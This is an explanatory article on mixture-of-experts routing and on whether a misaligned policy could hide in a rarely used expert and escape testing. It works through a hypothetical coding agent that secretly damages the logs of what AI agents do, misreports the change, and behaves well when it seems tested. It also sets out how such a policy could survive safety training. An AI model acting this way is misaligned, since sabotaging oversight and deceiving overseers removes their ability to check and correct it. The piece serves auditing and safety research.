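# Whether a Mixture-of-Experts Model Could Confine a Misaligned Policy to a Rarely Used Expert

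## How mixture-of-experts models route tokens

A mixture-of-experts language model runs only a small part of its neural network on each piece of text. If such a model could keep bad behaviour in a part that ordinary testing rarely runs, a developer could test the model at length, see nothing wrong, and release it with the behaviour intact.

Whether a misaligned policy could be confined to a rarely used expert depends a good deal on how the model chooses which experts to run. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Song et al., 2025) traces the idea to early adaptive learning systems, in which a "gating function" sent each input to the most relevant of several specialised networks, or experts. The approach became practical at scale once researchers could train networks that activate only a few experts at a time. By 2020, one such model, the translation system GShard, had 600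 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training). This design limits computation because even a model with an enormous number of parameters uses only a small fraction of them to process each token.

### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer adds the result of its computation to the vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the most recent token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

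A layer has two parts. The first, attention, is the only place where tokens exchange information. It copies information from earlier tokens into the current token's residual stream, so the vector for "bank" can reflect that the sentence is about a river. The second part, the feed-forward network, works on one token's vector at a time. It multiplies the vector by a large matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return it to its original width.

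In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, each layer has one feed-forward network that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token.

Every token usually uses the same attention weights, as in a dense model. There are a few exceptions, such as JetMoE, which makes attention sparse as well as the feed-forward part, but *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists this among the branches on which the field has not settled. A typical mixture-of-experts model therefore has many parameters that every token shares, and bad behaviour could be encoded in them just as it could in a dense model.

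### The router and its formulas

Write $h$ for a token's vector as it reaches the experts, and $N$ for the number of experts in the layer. The router is usually just a matrix $P$ with one row per expert. Multiplying gives each expert a score:

$$g = Ph$$

The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores and skips the rest. This is top-$k$ selection. Call the chosen set $T$. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive routing weights:

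$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{g_j}}$$

Finally the layer runs the chosen experts, multiplies each one's output $E_i(h)$ by its weight, and adds up the results:

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} w_i E_i(h)$$

The layer then adds $y$ to the residual stream. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) describes this version for OLMoE-1B-7B, a small model whose weights, training data, code and logs are all public. Other versions differ in the details. In the one that Zhang and colleagues describe, the layer adds random noise to the scores, keeps the $k$ highest, and applies softmax only to those, so the $k$ weights always sum to 1. The noise is meant to stop a few experts from receiving all the tokens early in training.

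Some models add shared experts, which process every token whatever the router's scores. With $M$ of them, written $S_1$ to $S_M$, the output becomes

$$y = \sum_{m=1}^{M} S_m(h) + \sum_{i \in T} w_i E_i(h)$$

Shared experts are usually included so that they can capture common knowledge and leave the routed experts free to specialise, as *Beyond Task-Agnostic* (2026) explains for DeepSeek-MoE-16B. Developers disagree on whether this helps. Muennighoff and colleagues tried a shared expert, found it ineffective and left it out. Shared experts run in every test of the model, as attention does, so a policy confined to a rarely used expert could not be in them.

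### One token through a layer

Take a toy layer with four experts and $k = 2$, in a model whose vectors have only two numbers. A token arrives with $h = (2, 1)$. The router's rows are:

- Expert 1: $(-0.5, 1)$
- Expert 2: $(1, 0)$
- Expert 3: $(-1, 1)$
- Expert 4: $(0, 1)$

Expert 1's score is $-0.5 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 0$. Calculating the other scores the same way gives $g = (0, 2, -1, 1)$. The router selects experts 2 and 4 because they have the two highest scores.

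Softmax over all four scores gives weights of 0.087, 0.644, 0.032 and 0.237. Only the second and fourth matter now. Suppose Expert 2 outputs $(1, -1)$ for this token and Expert 4 outputs $(0, 3)$. Then

$$y = 0.644 \times (1, -1) + 0.237 \times (0, 3) \approx (0.64, 0.07)$$

and the token leaves the layer with a residual stream of about $(2.64, 1.07)$. Had the layer dropped the losers before the softmax, the weights would have been 0.731 and 0.269, and the output a little larger.

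The router did not select Experts 1 and 3 for this token, so overwriting their weights with random numbers would leave $y$ unchanged. In training, this token would not update either expert's weights. This raises the worry about hidden behaviour, because if no test input leads the router to select Expert 3, no test output can depend on Expert 3's weights.

Suppose the same word appears in a different sentence, where attention has put different information into its residual stream, and it reaches the router as $h = (-1, 1)$. The scores are now 1.5, −1, 2 and 1, so the word goes to experts 3 and 1, a completely different pair from before. In principle, then, routing can depend on context as well as on the word itself.

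An expert can affect tokens that are never routed to it. Expert 3's output goes into the residual stream of the token it processed, and attention in later layers can copy it from there to other tokens. Routing even one early prompt token to Expert 3 could, in principle, affect everything the model writes afterwards.

### Every token, every layer

The model repeats this procedure for each token in each layer, so it never assigns a whole conversation to a "chemistry expert" or a "French expert". Each layer has its own router and experts, and Expert 17 in layer 3 has no special connection with Expert 17 in layer 4. A token's route is the sequence of experts it passes through, and neighbouring tokens in the same sentence can take quite different routes.

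OLMoE-1B-7B has 16 layers with 64 experts each, and the router in each layer selects 8 experts per token. The model therefore has 1,024 experts, and each layer has about 4.4 billion possible sets of eight. Processing a 100-token prompt involves 12,800 expert selections.

Each expert is small. In OLMoE-1B-7B, an expert consists of three 2,048-by-1,024 matrices, which hold roughly 6.3 million parameters, or about 0.09% of the model. Attention and the vocabulary tables, which are available to every token, account for nearly half a billion parameters. Each token also uses eight experts in each of 16 layers, which brings the total to the 1.3 billion active parameters, out of 6.9 billion, that Muennighoff and colleagues report.

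The leading open-weight models of 2026 (models whose parameters anyone can download) are far bigger and sparser. According to DeepSeek-AI's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 61 layers has one shared expert and 384 routed experts, six of which run per token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 896 experts per layer, 16 of which run per token, plus two shared experts.

| | OLMoE-1B-7B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi K3 |
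|---|---|---|---|
| Layers with experts | 16 | 61 | 92 |
| Routed experts per layer | 64 | 384 | 896 |
| Selected per token | 8 (12.5%) | 6 (1.6%) | 16 (1.8%) |
| Shared experts per layer | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Routed experts in the whole model | 1,024 | 23,424 | 82,432 |
| Parameters active per token | 1.3 of 6.9 billion | 49 billion of 1.6 trillion | 104 billion of 2.8 trillion |

Moonshot's newer model, K3.1 Pro, should have the same expert layout. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a post-trained version of K3, meaning K3 with further training. The main architectural change Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* is to attention, in 24 of the 93 layers.

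An expert's usage is the share of tokens in a given body of text for which the router selects it. The table gives a baseline for what "rarely used" could mean. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro's routers chose experts evenly, each routed expert would have a usage of 1.6%, and a test suite of a million tokens would run each one about 15,600 times. An expert that rarely runs during testing must have a usage far below 1.6% on the test text. Developers also use load balancing, which pushes routers towards equal use and so makes such an expert less likely. But usage depends on the text. An expert that almost never runs on English web pages might run constantly on other material, and a tester who used only web pages would not know.

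The large models also depart from the textbook formulas in a few ways that matter here:

- **Fixed routing in early layers.** DeepSeek-V4-Pro's first three layers have no learned choice of experts. A hash function, a fixed rule applied to the token's identity number, picks them, so a given token gets the same six experts in such a layer every time, whatever the context. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, each expert there would serve some 2,000 different ones if the hash spreads them evenly. No expert in those layers can be set aside for a *situation*.
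- **A different scoring curve.** DeepSeek replaces softmax with another increasing function of the scores. Such a change, taken alone, alters how much each chosen expert contributes but leaves the ranking alone.
- **Compressed inputs.** Kimi K3 uses a design that *LatentMoE* (2026) sets out, in which the layer first shrinks the token's vector and then does the routing and the expert computation in the smaller space. In K3 the vector goes from 7,168 numbers to 3,584. The saving pays for more experts, and for more of them per token.
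- **Altered residual streams.** DeepSeek-V4 makes the residual stream four times as wide, although each layer still reads an ordinary-sized vector from it. Kimi K3, as Raschka explains, instead adds connections that let a layer draw on the outputs of earlier layers with varying weight.

All of these variations still score the experts, select some of them and take a weighted sum of their outputs. But a result from a small, plain model like OLMoE-1B-7B may not carry over unchanged to models that use them.

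DeepSeek's report also uses the word "expert" for whole models that the company trains separately on mathematics, coding and other areas before training a single final model to imitate them. These models are unrelated to the experts inside a layer. Despite its name, a routed expert may not specialise in a subject that a human would recognise.

### Misaligned policies, trigger contexts and scheming

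A policy is a way of choosing outputs. It is misaligned if it serves ends that the developers did not intend.

Suppose a company uses a model as a coding agent, and the model writes sound code on nearly every job. But when the job is to edit the software that records what AI agents do, the model inserts a small fault that loses some of the records, and describes the change as tidying up. The model has a misaligned policy that appears only on a narrow class of inputs, called the trigger context, which here is requests to edit the recording software. If the model also leaves the fault out whenever the job looks like a test, the policy is deceptive.

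Two quite different models could behave this way.

In the first case, someone planted the behaviour by training the model on examples that paired a certain file name with faulty code. The model learned to write faulty code when that file name appears. This doesn't require it to have any view about what the records are for or who reads them.

The second model is scheming. It has its own goal, such as operating without oversight. It infers from the evidence it has that these records are part of the oversight, and it judges whether anyone would catch the fault. It behaves well the rest of the time as part of the same plan, since a model that misbehaved openly would soon be retrained.

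Two changes to the job would tend to tell these models apart. Renaming the file should remove the planted behaviour but not stop the schemer, which was responding to what the file does. If the old name is then restored and the model is told that an engineer will check every line, the planted fault would still appear, but the schemer would hold back. Real cases could be messier, because someone could plant a trigger as abstract as "signs that this is not a test", and a model might generalise it well beyond the training examples.

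A router that scores vectors with a single matrix could plausibly learn to send one odd file name to one expert. A judgement about oversight draws on reading code, understanding people's intentions and planning, all of which the model also uses for honest work, so it is much less obvious that it would fit in an expert that handles nothing else. No study has yet found a deceptive policy that arose by itself inside an expert. Experiments so far have studied stand-ins, such as a model's refusal of harmful requests, triggers that researchers planted, and bad habits that came from training on narrow data, and these can be far easier to confine than a deceptive policy.

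## What it would take for one expert to hold a misaligned policy

Saying that a behaviour is "in" an expert can be a strong claim or a weak one. The two claims differ in what happens to the behaviour when someone ablates the expert (switches it off) and in what else the expert does.

The strongest claim is exclusive isolation, in which the behaviour depends on experts that the router selects almost only in the trigger context. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found a harmless near-example. They had a language model write a one-sentence description of each of hundreds of experts, based on the 20 passages where that expert contributed most. One expert in layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model with 128 experts per layer, seemed to deal with Iranian administrative geography. When a text moves from province to county to district, this expert makes place names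 and census-style phrasing more likely. If switching it off removed only the model's ability to handle text about Iranian districts, that would be exclusive isolation. The description alone doesn't establish this, because the router could also send the expert many tokens to which it contributes little.

In partial localisation, removing a few experts stops the behaviour, but the model also uses those experts for ordinary tasks. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removed ten of the 15,677 experts in DeepSeek-R1, and its score on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 97.6% to 4%. Its score on graduate-level science questions also fell, from 71.5% to 5%, so the ten experts were not specific to mathematics.

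The case for confinement is weakest when behaviour is distributed, so that no small set of experts accounts for what the model does. In *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) kept only the most active 75% of experts in two models, and performance fell by more than 10%. They concluded that fragments of useful knowledge were spread across many rarely used experts.

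A tester should worry most about exclusive isolation, where the experts that hold the policy do nothing else. Experts that also do ordinary work run during ordinary tests and change during ordinary training, so testing is more likely to reveal a policy they hold and training is more likely to alter it.

### The premises

Take the coding model that spoils the records of what AI agents do. Exclusive isolation of that policy requires all of the following:

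1. Some router receives a vector that represents the trigger context, so that a request to edit the recording software looks different from other coding work.
2. That router sends those tokens to particular experts, and sends few other tokens there.
3. Training puts the behaviour in those experts and not elsewhere.
4. The experts' output is enough to change what the model does.
5. The change lasts over enough tokens to finish the job.

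Routers do respond to more than the current word, although researchers disagree about how finely the routing separates contexts. The premise about training most needs an argument. When a model learns from a token, the training algorithm adjusts every component that helped process it, including attention. This procedure doesn't reward putting a new behaviour in one expert rather than spreading it over all of them.

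Research on ordinary skills suggests that they are spread across many experts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked at the individual neurons inside experts, meaning the intermediate numbers that each expert computes. For nine kinds of text, including code and medical questions, they identified the neurons that contributed most, and then the ones that stood out for only one kind. On average across six models, the experts with an unusually large share of one kind's neurons made up 13% to 23% of all experts and held 66% to 83% of those neurons. Although the neurons were concentrated, in OLMoE they still occupied about 11 such experts in every layer, and these experts served other kinds of text too. Medicine is a much broader category than "requests to edit the recording software", and a narrower behaviour might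 need fewer experts.

Zhou and colleagues also found that post-training hardly changed which neurons mattered most. The correlation between rankings at successive checkpoints was above 0.99, compared with 0.84 to 0.94 during pre-training. A model that learns a bad policy late in training therefore probably uses its existing division of labour rather than repurposing an expert. But these rankings come from ordinary text, so they could miss a change that appears only in the trigger context.

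A policy could also become isolated indirectly. Training might first spread it widely through the model, and later training might then gradually remove it everywhere except in experts that process none of the later text.

### Why safety training could miss it

The best argument for isolation is that an expert receives no gradient from a token unless the router sends the token to that expert. The gradient is the set of adjustments that training computes for the model's parameters. An unselected expert contributes nothing to the output, so small changes to its parameters would not change the error, and its gradient is exactly zero. Safety training therefore leaves an expert unchanged if the router never selects it for any of the training text.

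Write $p_i$ for expert $i$'s usage on the training text, and $Z_i$ for the gradient that a token produces when the router does select the expert. He and colleagues write the expert's average gradient as

$$\nabla_i = p_i \, \mathbb{E}[Z_i \mid \text{router selects } i]$$

Of $T$ training tokens, the expert learns from $Tp_i$ on average. If safety training uses 100 million tokens, an expert used for 1.6% of tokens, the even share in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, learns from 1.6 million, while an expert used for one token in 50 million learns from two.

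Those two tokens could matter more than the formula suggests. Adam, the usual training algorithm, divides each parameter's adjustment by a running measure of how large its gradients have been, so an occasional token can move a rarely used expert about as far in one step as a frequently used expert moves. The expert is therefore reliably protected only when its usage on the safety text is almost exactly zero.

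Weight decay normally reaches idle experts as well. It shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, whatever the gradient. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay coefficient $\lambda$, a parameter that gets no gradient for $T$ steps ends up multiplied by

$$(1 - \eta\lambda)^T \approx e^{-\eta\lambda T}$$

With illustrative values of $\lambda = 0.1$, $\eta = 10^{-5}$ and 1,000 steps for a round of fine-tuning, the parameter shrinks by 0.1%. An expert's output depends on the product of three matrices, so it shrinks by roughly 0.3%. Halving the output would take about 230,000 steps, so weight decay at this rate would not remove the policy.

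In pre-training, by contrast, with $\eta = 3 \times 10^{-4}$ and 100,000 steps, an idle expert's parameters shrink to 5% of their original size and its output to roughly a hundredth of a percent. An unused expert could therefore survive fine-tuning nearly intact, but probably not most of a pre-training run. The policy would have to be learned late in training, or the trigger context would have to appear in the training text often enough to keep refreshing it.

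Some experiments support the idea that training can leave bad experts in place. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, fine-tuned an entire OLMoE model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's refusals. Against one type of attack, the share of harmless answers rose from 47% to 99%. When they forced the fine-tuned model to use the original model's choice of experts while processing the prompt, the share fell to 61%, so much of the improvement had come from sending the prompts to different experts.

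Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, report the same problem in unlearning, which is training meant to delete particular knowledge. Standard methods often steered questions away from the experts that held the knowledge. When an attacker forced those experts back into use, the recovery rate was 11% for standard methods and 3% for a method that restricted the rerouting. One reason, they suggest, is that a single small matrix controls every expert in a layer, so changing the router is the easier way to reduce the error.

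In both experiments, however, the training text did bring out the unwanted behaviour. Safety training that never includes the trigger context does not specifically push the router or the expert to change. Dense models have the same problem, since training can't penalise a behaviour that never appears. Sparse routing adds protection from accidental damage. In a dense model, every training token can alter the single feed-forward network in each layer and might disrupt an unrelated behaviour stored there, whereas an idle expert avoids these changes.

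An unused expert can also stay unused because of how the router learns. *VER* (2025), which concerns a vision model for robots, analyzes the router's gradients and finds that unselected experts get only weak, indirect adjustments to their scores. Those adjustments don't depend on what the experts would have computed, so an expert might stay unused even where using it would help. Load balancing exists partly to prevent this.

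### Something has to detect the trigger

The main objection to isolation is that a policy that appears only in a trigger context needs some way to detect that context. An expert that runs only in that context can't do the detecting, because detection must happen before the router chooses the expert. It must therefore happen in attention and the earlier layers.

Attention processes every token of every test. If the model learned a special detector for the policy, which for a schemer is arguably the more important half of it, and that detector sits in attention, then it runs on every token, receives gradients throughout training, and is present for an auditor to find.

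Training can also change which inputs reach an expert without changing the expert itself. *SEUF* (2024), an earlier study of unlearning, reports that expert selection drifted during training even with the routers frozen. Each router acts on vectors from earlier layers, and training had changed some of those layers. Ordinary safety training could cause the same drift in the coding model. The faulty expert would keep its parameters, but it might stop receiving requests to edit the recording software, or start receiving other requests.

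A decent reply is that the router itself could be the detector. A model that writes code has ordinary reasons to represent whether a file records what AI agents do and whether the user wants to change that file. Suppose its vectors contain one number for each of these facts, equal to 1 when the fact is true and 0 otherwise, and the router's row for the faulty expert multiplies each number by 2. The expert's score is then 4 when both are true, 2 when one is, and 0 when neither is. If an expert needs a score of about 3 to make the top $k$ in that layer, the faulty expert runs only when someone asks to change the recording software. The model needs no extra machinery in attention, and the two features look innocent because honest coding uses them too.

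The cut-off varies by token because it depends on the other experts' scores. If it drops to 1.5, either feature alone will be enough for the router to select the expert. A router can therefore reserve an expert for the trigger context only if the expert scores much higher there than in any other context.

The reply also works much better for some triggers than for others. A coding model would represent "this file records what agents do" anyway. It might also represent "nobody will check this change", since that could help it predict text about code review. But if the model has to infer from scattered evidence that nobody will check, the expert supplies only the response. It then seems wrong to say that the expert holds the misaligned policy, because it holds only one harmful behavior that the policy uses. Removing the expert would leave the model's judgement that nobody will check intact,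 and that judgement could still influence behavior through other experts.

### How much one expert can change

Suppose the router does select the faulty expert. The layer's output is the weighted sum $y = \sum_i w_i E_i(h)$. Change expert $e$'s output from $E_e(h)$ to $E'_e(h)$, and leave the selection and the weights alone. Every other term cancels:

$$y' - y = w_e \left( E'_e(h) - E_e(h) \right)$$

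$$\|y' - y\| = w_e \, \|E'_e(h) - E_e(h)\|$$

The double bars denote a vector's length. So changing an expert can alter its layer's output by at most the routing weight times the size of the change in the expert's output. *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives the special case in which the expert's output becomes zero and the layer loses exactly $w_e E_e(h)$.

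Now take eight experts with equal weights that sum to 1, so each weight is 0.125, and let every expert's output have length 1.

- Switching one expert off changes the layer's output by 0.125.
- Replacing its output with a perpendicular vector of the same length changes it by about 0.18.
- Reversing its output changes it by 0.25, the most that any output of that length could manage.

The size of this change relative to the layer's output depends on the other seven experts. If all eight outputs originally pointed the same way, the layer's output had length 1, and the reversal changes it by a quarter. If they were all perpendicular to one another, the layer's output had length 0.35, and the reversal changes it by about 70%. Qwen3's weights sum to 1, but Cheng and colleagues point out that those in OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2 sum to less, which lowers the limit further.

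A single expert could still have a large effect, because the formula places no limit on how large an expert's output can be. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Su and colleagues found three experts whose largest output values were 744, 540 and 430, while the next largest in the whole model was 63.5. Removing those three, out of 6,144, made the model's writing repetitive and cut its score on school mathematics problems from 90% to 42%. Removing experts at random made almost no difference. An expert that handled only trigger tokens could develop outputs this large without hurting the model's predictions on ordinary text, because ordinary text would never pass through it.

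The limit also applies to only one layer. A small change there could alter which of two almost equally likely next tokens the model picks, or send the token to other unusual experts in later layers, which add their own contributions. The formula also fails if the remaining weights change. Cheng and colleagues switched off the less active half of the experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 9 to 17. When they also scaled up the surviving weights to sum to 1, it rose to more than 258,000, which shows that the overall size of what a layer adds can matter far more than which experts are missing.

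The expert doesn't have to run on every token for the change to last, because attention can carry its effect forward. The jailbreak experiment gives some evidence of this. Liang and colleagues controlled the routing only while the model processed the prompt, and this still changed its answers. However, they controlled every layer, so the result doesn't show that one expert would be enough. How long the change must last depends on the policy. One bad line of code might be enough to lose some records, while deceiving a user through a long conversation would require the change to last much longer.

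### Whether experts compute different things

A policy could hardly be confined to one expert if neighbouring experts computed nearly the same function. Research from 2026 mostly finds that experts compute different functions, but on overlapping inputs.

In *Geometric Asymmetry in MoE Specialization*, Liu (2026) measured how each expert's output responds to small changes in its input. On a scale where 1 means two experts respond identically and 0 means their responses are unrelated, the average similarity was between 0.03 and 0.09 in Mistral's 8x7B model and about 0 in an early Qwen model. Two large tables of random numbers would also score about 0, so these results show that the experts aren't copies of one another, but don't show that each has a clearly defined role. The experts' input regions were less distinct, with an average distance of 2.1 to 2.7, where 3.5 would mean no overlap.

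Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, found even more overlap. In six models, the inputs to two different experts typically differed about as much as the inputs to a single expert. Even so, the selected experts fitted their tokens better than comparable sets did in all 18 layers tested. Adding lower-ranked selected experts improved next-token prediction in 24 of 39 comparisons, and the other 15 were inconclusive. But the benefit of each added expert shrank quickly. In the last layer of OLMoE, the first expert added after the top-ranked one helped about 30 times as much as the last. On ordinary text, at least, an expert that is only just selected tends to have little effect.

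It is less clear how many experts have a job that a person could name. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that a manual inspection of all 8,192 experts in one model found about 15% that clearly specialized in a single topic and 12% that were catch-alls for common tokens and odd fragments. Herbst and colleagues, however, think most experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. When given a description of an expert, another language model could usually tell which texts that expert had been active on.

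The test of selectivity is weaker than it looks. When OLMoE was given prompts written for other experts, the router left out the expert under study 80% of the time. But for any one token, the router skips 87.5% of the experts in each OLMoE layer, so it would leave out a randomly chosen expert even more often. The descriptions may well be right about what an expert does when it contributes strongly, but they aren't good evidence that it does nothing else, which exclusive isolation requires.

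### Routing weights and probabilities

It is tempting to think of a mixture of experts as a committee in which each expert favours some way of behaving and the router decides how far to trust it. That was closer to the truth of the original design, which Jacobs and colleagues introduced in 1991 and Jordan and Jacobs extended in 1994. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*, study a model of that kind:

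$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_j \pi_j(x) \, \phi(y - h_j(x))$$

Here $h_j(x)$ is expert $j$'s complete prediction for the input $x$, and $\phi$ is a bell curve that allows for error around that prediction. The gate $\pi_j(x)$ is the probability that expert $j$ produces the answer.

Suppose one expert predicts 0, another predicts 10, and their gates are 0.9 and 0.1. The mixture gives an answer near 0 with probability 0.9 and near 10 with probability 0.1. If the second expert were a misaligned policy, its gate would be the probability of misbehaviour on that input. A layer in a modern language model would instead compute $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1$, which matches neither expert's output, and pass the result to dozens of later layers, which transform it further.

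The two designs also assign credit differently. In the probabilistic version, if the correct answer turns out to be 10, nearly all the credit goes to the second expert despite its small gate, because only its prediction explains the answer. Jacobs and colleagues wanted this competition so that a single expert would learn to handle each kind of case. Modern layers train the selected experts on the sum of their outputs, so each one adjusts to correct the error left by the others. The old design therefore directly pushed each behaviour towards a single expert, a pressure that today's models mostly lack.

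A modern model has no gate that assigns weights to ways of behaving. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs 366 routed experts on each token, and each expert's routing weight applies to a single vector in a single layer. A suspect expert with a routing weight of 0.02 could make sabotage certain if its output is large and points in the right direction, or cause none if nothing later in the network responds to it. The weight therefore can't be read as a 2% chance of sabotage.

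## What routers respond to: tokens, syntax, topic and context

A router can reserve an expert for a trigger context only if it can distinguish that context from others. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about which differences affect routing. Some found that routing depends on individual words, others that it depends on subject matter. If it depended only on individual words, a router could reserve an expert for an odd file name, but not for a situation in which nobody will check a change.

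### The reports of 2024

*Mixtral of Experts* (2024) describes Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model with eight experts per layer, two of which run per token. Its developers counted how often each expert ran on different parts of the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources. The choice of expert depended little on subject, and the clearest patterns were syntactic. The word "self" in Python code often went through the same expert, as did "Question" in English. The tokens that indent code always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers.

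*OpenMoE* (2024) reports that another early model always sent a given token to the same expert, whatever the context. One expert received "has" and "had", and another received "will" and "would". The routing settled very early in training and hardly changed afterward. The developers inferred that once an expert has learned to handle a token, sending that token elsewhere raises the error, so training pushes the token back to the original expert.

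By contrast, the OLMoE report of the same year found that OLMoE's experts had clear preferences for some kinds of text, while Mixtral's mostly did not. Muennighoff and colleagues compared each expert's share of the tokens from a given kind of text with the 12.5% that even routing would produce. One possible reason for the difference is that Mixtral's developers may have made its experts by copying the feed-forward networks of a trained dense model, which would have given the experts less chance to specialize.

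### Similar vectors get similar scores

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) tried to explain these patterns from the router's mathematics in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. The router is a single matrix, so two tokens with nearly the same vector should get nearly the same scores.

Their Proposition 1 makes this exact. Take many token vectors and find the $r$ directions that account for most of their size. Let $\Pi_r$ be the operation that keeps the part of a vector lying along those main directions and drops the rest. For two tokens with vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$, and a router with matrix $P$,

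$$\|Ph_i - Ph_j\| \le \|P\Pi_r\| \, \|\Pi_r(h_i - h_j)\| + \|P(I - \Pi_r)(h_i - h_j)\|$$

The left side is the distance between the two tokens' lists of expert scores. $\|P\Pi_r\|$ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch any vector along the main directions. The scores therefore differ by at most that factor times the size of the tokens' difference along the main directions, plus the size of the router's output for the leftover difference. The proof splits $h_i - h_j$ into its main and leftover parts and applies the triangle inequality.

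In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, keeping 1,200 of the 2,048 directions left almost no remainder. Tokens with similar vectors must then get similar scores. Pairs of tokens from 16 web passages did in all five models the researchers checked.

Tokens with very different vectors sometimes got similar scores, so similar scores do not imply similar vectors. The paper's proposition supports only the claim that similar vectors are "sufficient" for similar expert use, although the abstract calls them "both necessary and sufficient". Even sufficiency needs qualification, because the bound applies to scores, and a tiny change in scores can swap two experts near the cut-off. When the researchers kept only the 1,200 main directions, the top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens.

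This leaves room for a hidden trigger. Two prompts that differ only in whether a test is under way might produce almost identical vectors. If they differ by 0.1 along one minor direction, and an expert's row in the router multiplies that direction by 20, the expert's score changes by 2, which could easily determine whether it runs. So although trained routers tend to send similar inputs to similar experts, they may not do so for a particular pair of prompts.

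### The same word in different contexts

Attention lets routing depend on context, and tests on trained models suggest that it does. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick put the word "apple" into an everyday passage and a passage of code, and ran both through gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with 32 experts per layer. The two uses of the word shared most of their experts in the first layer and fewer in later layers. A six-token sentence placed in an everyday passage and a medical one gave a similar result. The researchers suspect that OpenMoE's fixed routing came from too little training.

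*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* reports the same for "bank". The sets of experts used for the word in "muddy river bank" and "the central bank" overlapped by only 14% at the first two routing steps and 33% at the third. The few shared experts mostly dealt with grammar.

These are single examples, and someone could have picked them because they worked. In a broader check, Zhou and colleagues measured how much the most important individual neurons for one kind of text overlapped with those for another. They then repeated the measurement using only tokens that occurred in all nine kinds. Only 6 to 11 distinct tokens did, but they made up 9% to 16% of the text.

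| OLMoE, top 6.25% of neurons | All tokens | Shared tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between two samples of the same kind of text | 74% | 86% |
| Overlap between different kinds of text | 24% | 48% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 51 | 37 |

Common words therefore explain part of what the different kinds of text have in common. But 74% to 91% of the gap remained, depending on the model. The same few words drew on different neurons in mathematics, medicine and code. This measure combines the choice of experts with what happens inside them, so it doesn't isolate the router. In a separate count of the router's selections, experts that held an unusually large share of one subject's neurons received 4 to 26 percentage points more of the selections on that subject than on others.

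### Prompts and answers

Context includes more than subject matter. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick passed 60 reasoning models' written solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together accounted for 80% of selections. They compared pairs of lists by dividing the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one.

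Solutions overlapped by about 60% both when different models solved the same problem and when the same model solved different problems. Repeated attempts at one problem by one model overlapped far more. (If two lists are the same length, 60% on this measure means they share three-quarters of their entries.) The writing style of the model that produced a solution seems to have affected the routing about as much as the mathematics did. A trigger context defined by meaning, such as a request to change the recording software, might therefore reach different experts depending on the style of the surrounding text.

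Routing can also change once the model starts to write. The same researchers gave Ling-mini, another mixture-of-experts model, pairs of related questions. Some pairs asked about different concepts in the same style, and others asked about one concept in both plain and mathematical language. While reading the prompts, the model used nearly the same experts for both questions in each pair. While answering, it kept using similar experts for some pairs but used very different ones for others, and the routing on the prompts did not predict which.

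In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a hard exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon used almost the same experts until the answer began. Researchers then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing them by their usage on a single handwritten paragraph. The model's error in predicting the prompts rose by less than 10%, but its error on text that included answers rose much more. The researchers think different prompts share experts because gpt-oss-20b begins nearly every answer with the same stock phrases, so its last layers prepare for the same output whatever the question. ERNIE-4.5, which doesn't reason before it answers, showed no comparable overlap between prompts.

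The coding model that spoils the records of what AI agents do receives the request in the prompt but writes the faulty line in its answer, so a log of routing on the prompt alone could show nothing unusual. Prompt routing still matters, because Liang and colleagues changed a model's answers to jailbreaks by controlling only that routing. An auditor would therefore want to log routing on both the prompt and the answer.

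### What a single expert does

The tasks that Herbst and colleagues attribute to experts are narrower than subjects but involve more than reacting to single words, so they fit neither side of the dispute. For example, expert 57 in layer 1 of OLMoE helps assemble chemical names from fragments such as "amine", and expert 3 in layer 4 continues patent and legal documents. An ERNIE expert reacts to "and" in "boots and the like" and makes "like" more probable.

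For part of their evidence, they trained small classifiers to recognise each of 58 concepts, including parts of speech and features of code, from a few neurons across 12 models. A single neuron inside an expert often did almost as well as many, whereas single neurons in dense models did much worse. The comparison somewhat favours experts, because the researchers searched every expert in every layer for the best result (OLMoE has 65,536 expert neurons per layer) and tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent there. The experiment concerns neurons, so it can't establish that a whole expert has one task.

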